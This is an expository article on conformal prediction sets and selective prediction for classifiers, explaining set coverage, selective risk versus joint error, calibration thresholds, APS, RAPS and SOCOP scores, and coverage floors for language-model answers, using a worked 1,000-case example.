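# Prediction sets and single predictions: what conformal coverage and selective risk guarantees promise about a classifier

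## Two promises about a classifier's output

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an X-ray or a request to a voice assistant, to one of a fixed list of classes. Every classifier in practical use makes mistakes, and two families of statistical methods bound how often. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes and guarantees that the set contains the true class at least a chosen fraction of the time. Selective prediction returns one class or none, and guarantees that the classes it returns are wrong at most a chosen fraction of the time.

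Selective prediction is the older idea. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer if each refusal carries a fixed penalty. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace conformal prediction to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. In their most common forms, both methods can be applied to a trained classifier without retraining it, and neither assumes that the classifier is accurate. If the classifier is bad, conformal prediction produces large sets and selective prediction withholds most answers.

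### Scores, calibration sets and exchangeability

Most classifiers give each class a positive number, and the numbers add up to 1. For a photograph of a skin mark, they might be 0.80 for a mole, 0.15 for an age spot and 0.05 for melanoma. The class with the highest number is the top class, which the classifier returns if it has to return exactly one. In many systems, the highest number is also the confidence score, which a selective classifier uses to rank inputs and decide which ones to answer.

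Ordinary training does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence scores behave like probabilities. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) describes a small text classifier that sorted requests to personal assistants, from the MASSIVE benchmark, into eight intents such as weather, alarms and music. It was right more than 90% of the time, but its confidence scores clustered between 0.15 and 0.65. A user who read those scores as probabilities of being correct would have thrown away many correct answers. Scores like these can still rank inputs usefully. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) require only that confidence scores give a coherent ranking. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of image classifiers, measures the ranking separately from whether the scores work as probabilities.

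Because the raw numbers carry no warranty, both methods check them against examples with known answers. The calibration set consists of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training, and from it the method computes a threshold. In conformal prediction the threshold decides which classes go into the set; in selective prediction it decides which inputs get an answer. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 calibration examples in their opening illustration and recommend about 1,000 for most purposes. (Confusingly, people also call a model "well calibrated" when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Computing a threshold from a calibration set does not bring that about.)

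Results on the calibration set carry over to a new input only under an assumption. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new example in any way would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The new example is then no more likely than any calibration example to be the hardest, so errors on the calibration set are a fair guide to errors on the new example. Guarantees for selective prediction usually make the slightly stronger assumption that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

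### An example with 1,000 cases

An invented example illustrates the guarantees with simple counts. In it, a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, which fall into three groups according to the probabilities it outputs.

| Group | Cases | Class probabilities | Top class right | Top class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.98, 0.02 | 588 | 12 |
| B | 250 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 200 | 50 |
| C | 150 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 75 | 75 |
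| All | 1,000 | | 863 | 137 |

The probabilities are listed in descending order, and the top class can differ from case to case. The example assumes that the stated probabilities are true, so the top class in group B is right in 80% of cases, or 200. This assumption is generous, as the MASSIVE scores show. It also removes sampling error, so any difference between two policies on these cases comes from what the policies count. Without a safeguard, the classifier is right in 863 cases and wrong in 137.

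### What each guarantee bounds

Write X for an input, Y for its true class and C(X) for the prediction set, the set of classes that a conformal method returns for X. The user picks an error level α, say 0.10. Conformal prediction then guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the set coverage. With α at 0.10, the set contains the true class for at least 90% of inputs. The inequality does not limit the size of the set, so a method that listed every class every time would satisfy it.

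For selective prediction, write Ŷ for the top class. The system accepts an input when its confidence score reaches the threshold, and the share of inputs that it accepts is the acceptance rate. The remaining inputs go to referral, which means that a person or a stronger system takes over the case. A guarantee can then limit either of two error probabilities:

joint error: P(accepted and Ŷ ≠ Y) ≤ α

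selective risk: P(Ŷ ≠ Y | accepted) ≤ α

Joint error counts the accepted mistakes against all inputs. Selective risk counts the same mistakes against the accepted inputs only, and so

selective risk = joint error ÷ acceptance rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv define selective risk as the joint error divided by the acceptance rate. At a threshold of 0.80 in the 1,000-case example, the system answers groups A and B, 850 cases in all, and gets 62 wrong. The joint error is 6.2%, the acceptance rate is 85%, and the selective risk is 0.062 ÷ 0.85, or about 7.3%.

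The gap is small there because the system accepts most inputs. A rule that answered only cases in group C would make 75 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Its joint error would be 7.5%, below an α of 0.10, even though half of its answers would be wrong. Because the acceptance rate never exceeds 1, a limit on selective risk also limits joint error to the same level. Deriving a limit on selective risk from a limit on joint error also requires knowing the acceptance rate.

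The "risk" in Basu's paper is joint error, the share of all requests that are both accepted and answered wrongly. The paper applies it to a cache that stores responses to common requests, serves a stored one when a small classifier is confident enough, and otherwise passes the request to a large language model. On NyayaBench v2, a harder benchmark with 20 intents, one method run at α = 0.20 accepted 26.0% of requests with a measured risk of 4.8%. Dividing 4.8% by 26.0% shows that roughly 18% of the responses the cache served were wrong. Both error rates are below the 20% limit, but reading 4.8% as the error rate of served responses would understate it by a factor of almost four.

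Selective risk and joint error suit different uses. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that selective risk is the figure to give a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. They prefer joint error, which they call "generalized risk", for comparing methods across many thresholds. It describes any case that enters the system, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it. The operator of a cache may reasonably care about joint error too, since it measures the share of all requests that get a wrong answer without warning. For a person deciding whether to act on an answer, selective risk is the relevant figure, as it is for the patient, because the system has already given the answer.

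Set coverage and selective risk also differ in how they count refusals. *Learn then Test* (2021), which presents a general method for choosing thresholds with guarantees, represents a refusal as the empty set. An empty set never contains the true class, so set coverage counts every refusal as a miss. The rule that answers groups A and B returns the true class in 788 of 1,000 cases, so its set coverage is 78.8%. Its selective risk, which excludes the 150 refusals, is 7.3%. The same outputs therefore fail a requirement of 90% set coverage but pass a 10% limit on selective risk.

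### Two meanings of "coverage"

The literature confusingly uses "coverage" for two different quantities. In work on conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set contains the true class. In work on selective prediction, it is the acceptance rate, the share of inputs the classifier answers, which can be high even when many of the answers are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the word in this second sense, as do Traub and colleagues. *ShiftGuard* does too, so the selective risk it reports at 70% coverage is the error rate among the 70% of inputs with the most trusted scores.

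Rabanser uses the word "coverage" in both senses in consecutive passages, and Basu uses both in one table. For MASSIVE at α = 0.10, Basu reports 90.4% coverage for conformal prediction, with an average of 1.67 classes per set, and 94.0% coverage for selective prediction, with a risk of 6.3%. The 90.4% is the share of requests whose set contained the true intent, while the 94.0% is the share of requests that received an answer, right or wrong, so the higher figure does not mean better performance. Calling the first "set coverage" and the second "acceptance rate" avoids the confusion.

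### On average, or with a stated confidence

A calibration set is a random sample, so the threshold computed from it can be too high or too low by chance. Guarantees differ in how they account for this variation.

The standard conformal guarantee averages over both the draw of the calibration set and the new input. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that for any one calibration set, the actual set coverage is close to 1 − α but may be below it. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.10, it is typically between 88% and 92%. They also give its exact distribution, Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where n is the size of the calibration set and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For these values that is Beta(901, 100), which has a little under half of its weight below 90%. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year therefore has close to an even chance of running below its nominal level, though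 probably not far below.

Other guarantees attach a confidence level, 1 − δ. The user picks a small δ, and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. In the form that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for selective risk,

P(selective risk > α) < δ,

where the probability concerns the calibration draw alone. They set δ to 0.001 in their experiments, so that fewer than one calibration set in a thousand should yield a threshold that breaks the bound. An experiment in *Learn then Test* on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, which tolerates a selective risk above 15% for one draw in ten. The guarantee does not limit how far above, and the user has no way of telling from the guarantee whether the draw in hand is a bad one.

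A guarantee about either sets or single answers can hold on average or with a stated confidence level. Angelopoulos and Bates show how large a calibration set must be to keep set coverage within a chosen margin of 1 − α with probability 1 − δ. They also describe conformal risk control, which gives an average guarantee for bounded losses that can only fall as the user makes the rule more cautious. Joint error is such a loss, since raising the threshold can only remove accepted mistakes. Conformal papers mostly give average guarantees and selective papers mostly give a confidence level, so "90% set coverage" and "10% selective risk with 90% confidence" differ both in what they measure and in the kind of guarantee they give. This second difference is easy to miss. Rabanser, for example, states that the conformal bound holds "with high probability" over the draw of the calibration set, which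 is a stronger claim than the standard theorem supports.

### Use without review

Using an output without review means acting on it before any person or stronger system has checked it, as when the assistant switches off the lights or the laboratory sends out the result. Referring cases for review avoids many of the resulting mistakes but takes time and money. A statistical guarantee is appealing because it might make referral unnecessary for a large share of cases.

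Suppose a user facing the 1,000 cases can tolerate errors in 10% of the answers she acts on. She cannot act on every top class, because 13.7% of them are wrong. She can set α to 0.10 and ask for set coverage, a limit on joint error or a limit on selective risk. She needs to know which of these promises lets her use an output without review. She cannot tell from the output alone, because a conformal method sometimes returns a set with exactly one class, which looks the same on the screen as a selective classifier's answer.

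## How conformal prediction builds a set that contains the true class

The user with 1,000 cases might first ask for set coverage of 90%. The usual way to get it is split conformal prediction, which trains the classifier on one set of examples and computes the threshold on another. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced it in 2002 as a version of conformal prediction that needs less computation. The original method, now called full conformal prediction, retrains the classifier for every class that a new input might have. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the general theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" while writing the book.

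### The procedure

Split conformal prediction starts from a trained classifier, n calibration examples and an error level α.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when class y fits input x badly. The simplest choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each calibration example.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q̂ is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
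4. For a new input, return every class whose score is at most q̂.

With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.10, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 450.9, so the threshold q̂ is the 451st smallest score. Under the simplest score, step 4 returns every class with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose that an earlier batch of 1,000 labelled cases, with exactly the same make-up as the 1,000-case example, serves as the calibration set. The true class then has these scores:

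| Score of the true class | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 588 | 588 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 788 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 863 |
| 0.70 | 45 | 908 |
| 0.85 or more | 92 | 1,000 |

For α = 0.10, k is 901, and the 901st smallest score is 0.70. The method therefore returns every class with a probability of at least 0.30. Cases in groups A and B get one class each, and cases in group C get two. The sets contain the true class for 908 of the 1,000 new cases: 588 in group A, 200 in group B and 120 in group C.

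### Why it works

The proof looks only at ranks. Let S be the score of the new example's true class. Nobody can compute S without knowing that class, but step 4 puts the true class in the set exactly when S ≤ q̂, that is, when S is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. If no two scores are equal, this happens exactly when S is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores, the n from calibration and the new one. Exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to n + 1 equally likely for S. Hence

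P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so set coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.10, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%, and the upper bound is 90.2%.

The n + 1 in step 3 matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration examples and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, and a new score has ten chances in eleven, or 91%, of ranking that low. Using n instead of n + 1 would give the ninth smallest score, which is at least as high as 90% of the calibration scores, but a new score has only nine chances in eleven, or 82%, of ranking that low. With fewer than nine examples, k exceeds n and no calibration score is high enough, so the method returns every class, which satisfies the guarantee trivially. At α = 0.01, this happens with fewer than 99 examples.

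The lower bound holds even when scores are tied, but ties can push set coverage above the upper bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that the excess is at most the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. The 1,000-case example has many ties, so its sets contain the true class 908 times instead of 900 or 901. Adding a little random noise to each score breaks the ties and restores the upper bound.

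The argument holds even if the scores are random noise, a case that Angelopoulos and Bates consider. The sets then contain random classes, but enough of them to include the true class as often as the user asked.

The same procedure can also be read as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each class. The test for a candidate class y adds 1 to the number of calibration scores that are at least as high as s(x, y), then divides by n + 1. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the result the conformal p-value and prove that the set consists of exactly the classes whose p-value is above α. A low p-value means that the input would look unusual beside the calibration examples if it belonged to class y. So a class is in the set because the calibration data did not rule it out, which is weaker than having evidence for it.

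A class's p-value is not the probability that the class is correct. In the example, the top class in group B has a score of 0.20. Of the 1,000 calibration scores, 412 are at least that high, so its p-value is 413/1,001, or 0.41. Yet that class is correct in 80% of the cases in group B.

### How set coverage varies with the calibration set

The set coverage on future inputs varies with the calibration set and follows the Beta distribution given earlier. To derive this distribution, we replace each calibration score with the share of the population whose score is no higher. Without ties, these shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, and its share is the future set coverage. That coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

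*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) connects this result to the classical theory of tolerance regions, in which statisticians had found the same Beta distribution by the 1940s. For 500 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the distribution is Beta(451, 50), with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The standard deviation is about 3.0 points with 100 examples, 0.9 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. Halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many labelled examples.

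A user who wants a stated confidence level can take a higher position k in the sorted list, choosing the smallest k for which Beta(k, n + 1 − k) puts a probability of at most δ below 1 − α. With 500 examples, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st. At least 95% of calibration sets then yield set coverage of 90% or more, and the average rises to 92.2%. With 100 examples, the threshold moves from the 91st score to the 96th and the average rises to 95%. The extra confidence makes the sets longer, and the increase is larger when labelled examples are scarce.

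The chance that set coverage falls short of 1 − α by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²), a bound that *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits to Vovk's 2012 paper. This bound is convenient because it doesn't require the Beta distribution, but it is loose. For 500 examples and a shortfall of 3 points, it gives 41%, while the Beta distribution gives about 2%.

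Both calculations assume independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is enough for the average guarantee but not for these calculations, because the distribution of calibration scores might not approach the population's. The calculations also apply only to split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct a contrived score for which full conformal prediction at α = 0.10, with enough data, has a nearly 10% chance of drawing training examples after which its sets never contain the true class. The average guarantee still holds because coverage is close to 100% for the other draws. A practical score is unlikely to behave this badly.

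### Adaptive and regularised scores

The proof works for any score fixed before calibration, so the user can choose one. The simplest score applies the same probability cut-off to every input. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) points out that this can give poor coverage on hard inputs even when the classifier's probabilities are correct. The same problem appears in the 1,000 cases, where the sets contain the true class in 98% of group A but only 80% of groups B and C, and the easy cases make up for the hard ones in the average.

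Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed a different score, and the resulting method is known as adaptive prediction sets, or APS. It ranks the classes from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches class y:

s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · π(x, y).

Here π(x, y) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y, ρ(x, y) is the total probability of all classes ranked above y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each input. For the skin mark with probabilities of 0.80 for a mole, 0.15 for an age spot and 0.05 for melanoma, "age spot" gets a score between 0.80 and 0.95, and "melanoma" gets one between 0.95 and 1.

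Calibration corrects the cut-off for adding classes to a set, because real classifiers' probabilities are not exactly right. If they were, the method could add classes until their total probability reached 90%, and the set would contain the true class 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives an illustration in which sets that hold 93% of the estimated probability contain the true class 90% of the time, so the method uses 93% as the cut-off.

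The 1,000-case example assumes correct probabilities, and its APS threshold is about 0.90. Cases in group C now get three classes, whose probabilities add up to 90%. Cases in group B always get their top class, and two-thirds of them also get the second. In group A, the top class alone has a probability of 0.98, which is more than the target, so the random number removes it in about 8% of cases and leaves an empty set. Set coverage is now 90% in each of the three groups, but the average set size rises from 1.15 to 1.42 classes.

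Oddly, the random number u can leave the easiest inputs with empty sets. Angelopoulos and Bates, whose own version of APS always returns at least one class, report that practitioners usually leave out the randomisation. Without it, set coverage can be somewhat above 1 − α.

Romano and colleagues tested the APS score on simulated data with ten classes, where they could compute the true probabilities. They estimated set coverage in the slice of inputs where it was lowest, with a target of 90%. Given the true probabilities, APS reached the target there, while the simple score and another competing method fell well short. With probabilities estimated by a random forest, APS was slightly below the target. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise describes APS as spreading set coverage more evenly than other conformal baselines when the true probabilities are unknown.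 APS only tends to do this, and the theorem still guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs.

APS has trouble when there are many classes. An image classifier spreads a little probability over a long tail of unlikely classes, and their order in the tail is mostly noise. To reach a cumulative total of, say, 93%, the method may have to include a large number of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the APS score:

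λ · max(0, rank of y − k_reg).

Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add no penalty to the first k_reg classes, then increase the penalty by λ for each class after them. If k_reg is 5, the sixth class has a penalty of λ and the seventh has 2λ, so scores rise quickly for later classes and the set ends sooner. The threshold is computed from the penalised calibration scores, so the set coverage guarantee is unchanged. The user has to choose λ and k_reg without looking at the calibration set, because the proof assumes the score function is fixed.

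APS and RAPS both achieved almost exactly 90% set coverage on ImageNet at α = 0.10 with the ResNeXt-101 network, but APS returned 19 classes on average and RAPS returned 2. The same guarantee can therefore apply to sets that a person could check quickly or to sets that hardly narrow the options.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction, and none of these scores is best for every purpose. They prove that, as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, the simplest score gives the smallest average set for a given set coverage. The sets built with the APS score without its random term approach the smallest sets that keep set coverage above a fixed level for nearly every input.

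### What the guarantee leaves out

A rule that ignores the input can achieve exactly 90% set coverage by randomly returning every class 90% of the time and no classes otherwise. It needs neither a classifier nor a calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates use this rule as an example of a valid but completely uninformative answer. On the 1,000 cases, it would return about 900 full lists and 100 empty ones, and the user would learn nothing about any case. Conformal prediction with a good classifier does far better, but this is because of the classifier and the score, not the guarantee.

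The guarantee also does not establish which class in the set is the answer. In group C, the set built with the simplest score contains two classes, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and it counts as a success if either is the true class. The classifier ranks one above the other, but the conformal guarantee does not cover that ranking.

A user who needs a single answer might take the most probable class from each set. In the 1,000-case example, every set built with the simplest score includes the classifier's top class, so the user gets the classifier's original answers. The sets contain the true class in 908 cases, but these answers are right in only 863, so the error rate is still 13.7%.

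## What the set guarantee costs in set size

The top class is right in 86.3% of the 1,000 cases, so a user who wants 90% set coverage has to accept some sets with more than one class. The average number of classes per set measures this trade-off. For any coverage target, there is a lowest possible average, which depends on how clearly the inputs indicate a single class.

### The smallest average set

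Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, looked for the rule with the smallest average set among all rules that reach a given set coverage:

minimise E|C(X)| subject to P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Write p(y | x) for the true probability of class y given input x. The best rule applies one cut-off t to every input and every class:

C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t},

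where t is the highest cut-off that still reaches the target.

Adding class y to the set for input x increases the set's size by one label and raises the chance that it contains the true class by p(y | x). Any other rule with the same set coverage as the cut-off rule leaves out some labels that the cut-off rule includes, each with a probability of at least t, and includes others, each with a probability below t. To make up for the lost coverage, it has to add at least as many labels as it left out, so its average set cannot be smaller. Sadinle and colleagues obtain the result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about hypothesis tests that rests on the same exchange.

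Split conformal prediction with the simplest score produces sets of this form, where t is 1 − q̂ and the classifier's estimates replace the true probabilities. Poor estimates make the sets larger than the minimum.

The cut-off t also determines how many extra labels a small increase in coverage requires. Lowering t slightly adds labels that each have a probability of about t of being correct. Covering one more case therefore requires about 1/t extra labels on average, or two at a cut-off of 0.50, ten at 0.10 and a hundred at 0.01.

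### Top-class accuracy as the turning point

Sets with at most one label cannot contain the true class more often than the top class is correct. If the target coverage is at or below the top-class accuracy, one label per input is enough. Above that, some sets need two or more labels, and the average set size rises quickly. If the predicted probabilities are the true ones, every class other than the top one has a probability of at most one half, so each additional covered case requires at least two more labels on average.

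For the 1,000 cases, the table shows the set size that each level of coverage requires. Each row lowers the cut-off to the next lower probability that occurs in the example.

| Cut-off t | Labels added | Cases newly covered | Labels per newly covered case | Set coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 588 | 1.02 | 58.8% | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 250 | 200 | 1.25 | 78.8% | 0.85 |
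| 0.50 | 150 | 75 | 2 | 86.3% | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | 3.3 | 90.8% | 1.15 |
| 0.15 | 250 | 37.5 | 6.7 | 94.55% | 1.40 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 | 10 | 96.05% | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 550 | 27.5 | 20 | 98.8% | 2.10 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 50 | 100% | 2.70 |

(The half-cases are expected values.) A 90% target puts the cut-off at 0.30, as before. For a 95% target, the threshold is the 951st smallest calibration score, which is 0.90, so the cut-off falls to 0.10. Set coverage is then 96.05%, and the average set has 1.55 labels. Group A still gets one label per case, but the 250 cases in group B get two and the 150 in group C get three, so 400 cases now have sets with more than one label. A 99% target includes every class with nonzero probability, and the average set has 2.70 labels.

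Ties in the example account for part of each step. A method that broke them at random could reach exactly 90% and 95% coverage with an average of about 1.12 and 1.45 labels per set. The minimum also applies only to the average over all inputs. The APS sets were larger because they evened out set coverage across the groups.

Below the turning point, the smallest average set size can fall below one label because the cut-off rule returns empty sets. With a 75% target, the cut-off in the example is 0.80 and everything in group C gets an empty set. Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to fill the empty sets. The quick one adds the top class to each. The other gives each class its own cut-off and lowers these in small steps, each time choosing the class that adds the fewest labels, until no set is empty. They prefer the second when the user wants to know which inputs are ambiguous. When they used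 it on handwritten digits from postal codes, many images that started with empty sets ended up with several labels, and people also found many of these images hard to read.

### Measured set sizes

Real classifiers only estimate class probabilities, so the size of their prediction sets has to be measured by experiment. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) compared several scores at α = 0.05 on three datasets. ImageNet contains images in 1,000 classes. TissueMNIST contains microscope images of human kidney cells in eight classes. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. For MMLU, they used the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from 2024, assigned to A, B, C and D. The table shows the average number of labels per set and, in brackets, the share of sets with more than one label.

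| Data and classifier | Classes | Simplest score | RAPS | One-label objective alone | SOCOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152-v2 | 1,000 | 2.27 (46.6%) | 3.16 (60.3%) | 249.5 (24.9%) | 2.48 (37.0%) |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | 1,000 | 1.29 (22.4%) | 1.38 (31.4%) | 136.2 (13.5%) | 1.36 (17.5%) |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-50 | 8 | 2.65 (78.8%) | 2.84 (84.4%) | 4.93 (56.2%) | 2.85 (63.8%) |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2.43 (67.5%) | 2.60 (77.9%) | 2.63 (54.4%) | 2.48 (58.7%) |

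All of these methods had set coverage of about 95%. The simplest score gave the smallest average set size in every row, as the theory predicts for good estimates. A better classifier reduces set size more than a better score. Replacing the ResNet with the ViT on ImageNet cut the average from 2.27 labels to 1.29, and no change of score reduced it by nearly as much.

Average set size also means little without the number of classes. An average of 2.27 labels out of 1,000 excludes nearly all of them, while an average of 2.43 out of four on MMLU keeps more than half.

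The 19 labels that Angelopoulos and colleagues got from APS on ImageNet in 2020, at the looser α of 0.10, show how much the tail of the ranking can enlarge a set. If 5% of the true classes in the calibration set are deep in that tail, 95% sets have to extend that far, where 1/t is enormous. Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that RAPS, with suitable parameters, does at least as well as always returning the same number of top classes. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, adding classes until the estimated probabilities reached 95% without calibrating the cut-off, and the sets from ResNet152-v2 averaged 45 labels.

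### Counting the sets with more than one label

Average set size may be the wrong thing to minimise. If a person has to step in whenever a set has more than one label, a set of two is nearly as bad as a set of six, so the user would rather have fewer such sets than shorter ones. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described this criterion in their 2005 book, and Wang and colleagues built a score around it.

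If the only aim is to minimise the share of sets with more than one label, adding a second label to a set increases that share, but adding further labels does not. The best rule therefore returns the top class when its probability is high enough and the full list of classes otherwise. In the 1,000-case example, this rule can reach 95% coverage by listing every class for group C and for 60 randomly chosen cases in group B. This reduces the number of cases with more than one label from 400 to 210, but increases the average set size from 1.55 labels to 1.72. On ImageNet with ResNet152-v2, a quarter of the images got all 1,000 labels.

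A set that lists every class is effectively a refusal to answer, but unlike an empty set, it always contains the true class. Sadinle and colleagues compared their sets with a classifier that may decline to answer, counting each refusal as a full list and adjusting the classifier to the same set coverage. For abalones sorted into three age groups, at 90% coverage, their sets averaged 1.78 labels, compared with 2.02 for the classifier that could decline. For ten handwritten digits, at 98% coverage, the averages were 1.27 and 2.09. Narrowing the answer to two or three classes helps more when there are many classes.

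Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction, or SOCOP, is a compromise. It starts from the objective

P(|C(X)| > 1) + λ · E|C(X)|,

so a set of k labels costs λk, plus a fixed charge of 1 if k is greater than 1. Take λ = 0.2 and a case from group C, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Going from one label to two costs 1.2 and adds 0.30 to the probability covered, a rate of 4 per unit. Going straight to three costs 1.4 and adds 0.40, a rate of 3.5. Three labels are the better buy, so the set skips size two altogether. The score of a class is the rate at which it enters the set, and split conformal prediction then calibrates the highest rate to accept. A very large λ gives back the simplest score, and λ = 0 gives the extreme rule.

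Wang and colleagues chose λ on a tuning sample separate from the calibration set. On TissueMNIST, the share of sets with more than one label fell from 78.8% under the simplest score to 63.8%, while the average set grew by 0.2 labels. Even under the extreme rule, 56.2% of sets had more than one label, so there was little room for further improvement. SOCOP's guarantee is still 95% set coverage over all inputs, which puts no limit on the errors among its one-label sets.

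### Two classes

With two classes, a prediction set can contain no label, one label or both. A set with both labels gives the user no new information, but it raises set coverage because it always contains the true class. All misses therefore occur among the sets with one label or none.

The share of inputs that get both labels is therefore a better measure of lost information than the average set size is. Suppose the predicted probabilities are correct and the top class is right for 80% of inputs. To reach 90% coverage, second labels have to cover another 10%. Each second label has a probability of at most one half, so at least 20% of inputs get both labels. If the less likely class has a probability of only 0.30 in the most doubtful cases, the share is at least 33%. At that minimum, the average set has only 1.33 labels, even though a third of the sets rule out neither class.

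With two classes, one cut-off cannot produce both empty sets and two-label sets, because an empty set requires a cut-off above one half and a two-label set requires a cut-off of one half or less. Sadinle and colleagues show that the same holds when each class has its own cut-off. The average set size therefore crosses one label exactly where the coverage target crosses the top-class accuracy. With more classes, a rule could give some inputs no labels and others two, and achieve coverage slightly above the top-class accuracy with an average set size of one.

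### When the right answer is missing from the candidates

A classifier with a fixed list of classes can always reach 100% set coverage by returning the whole list, but a language model that answers in free text has no such list. Conformal methods for free text usually ask the model the same question several times and build the set from its answers. The set succeeds if at least one of its answers matches the reference answer, so every possible set fails when the model never produces a right answer.

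This puts a floor under the error level. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call the floor the minimum risk level and estimate it from n calibration questions:

minimum α = (calibration questions without a right answer among the samples) ÷ (n + 1).

If the model fails to produce a right answer to 300 of 2,000 calibration questions, the floor is 300/2,001, or 15%. A user who asks for 90% set coverage then cannot have it, even if she accepts every sampled answer. (The calibration rule in the paper adds 1 to the number of misses, so it actually needs an α of at least 301/2,001. The difference matters only for small calibration sets.)

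Li and colleagues tested the floor on six collections of questions, including trivia, medicine and finance, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 20 sampled answers per question. The sets typically missed the promised coverage for targets below the floor, and stayed close to it or exceeded it for targets above the floor. Taking more samples lowered the floor, with diminishing returns, and a stricter standard for what counts as a match raised the floor. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would presumably have a lower floor on the same questions.

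The experiments also show that sets can increase coverage in free text, because the samples often included a right answer when the model's most likely answer was wrong. Coverage targets up to the accuracy of the single answer need only one answer. Targets between that accuracy and the floor can be met with longer sets, but no set can meet targets beyond the floor. Some of the length is repetition, since a model may give the same answer in different words. Li and colleagues shortened the sets by merging near-duplicates.

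*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps calibration questions for which no sampled answer is correct and gives each an infinite score. Dropping them would leave only questions that the model can answer, which are easier than those it will be asked in use. Multiple-choice questions can have the same floor if the method builds its sets only from the options the model happened to choose. The experiments used 20 sampled responses per four-option question and 50 per question from a benchmark with mostly ten options. For multiple-choice questions, at least, listing every option would remove the floor.

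### Coarser labels

A long set may be hard to read even when it is as short as the guarantee allows. Replacing several related classes with the name of their group can help. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2025) gives an ImageNet example in which the ordinary set contains "balance beam", "horizontal bar" and "parallel bars". The paper's method returns "gymnastic apparatus" instead, and the guarantee is then that the true class belongs to one of the named groups.

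The method needs a hierarchy of classes, such as the one the WordNet dictionary supplies for ImageNet, and a limit m on the number of names. For each input, it searches for combinations of at most m names whose classes have a total probability of at least τ, and picks the one that includes the fewest classes. The calibration set determines τ. A small change in τ can lead to a completely different combination, so set coverage may not fall steadily as τ falls. The method therefore starts with the highest, most conservative τ and tests lower values one by one, stopping at the first that fails.

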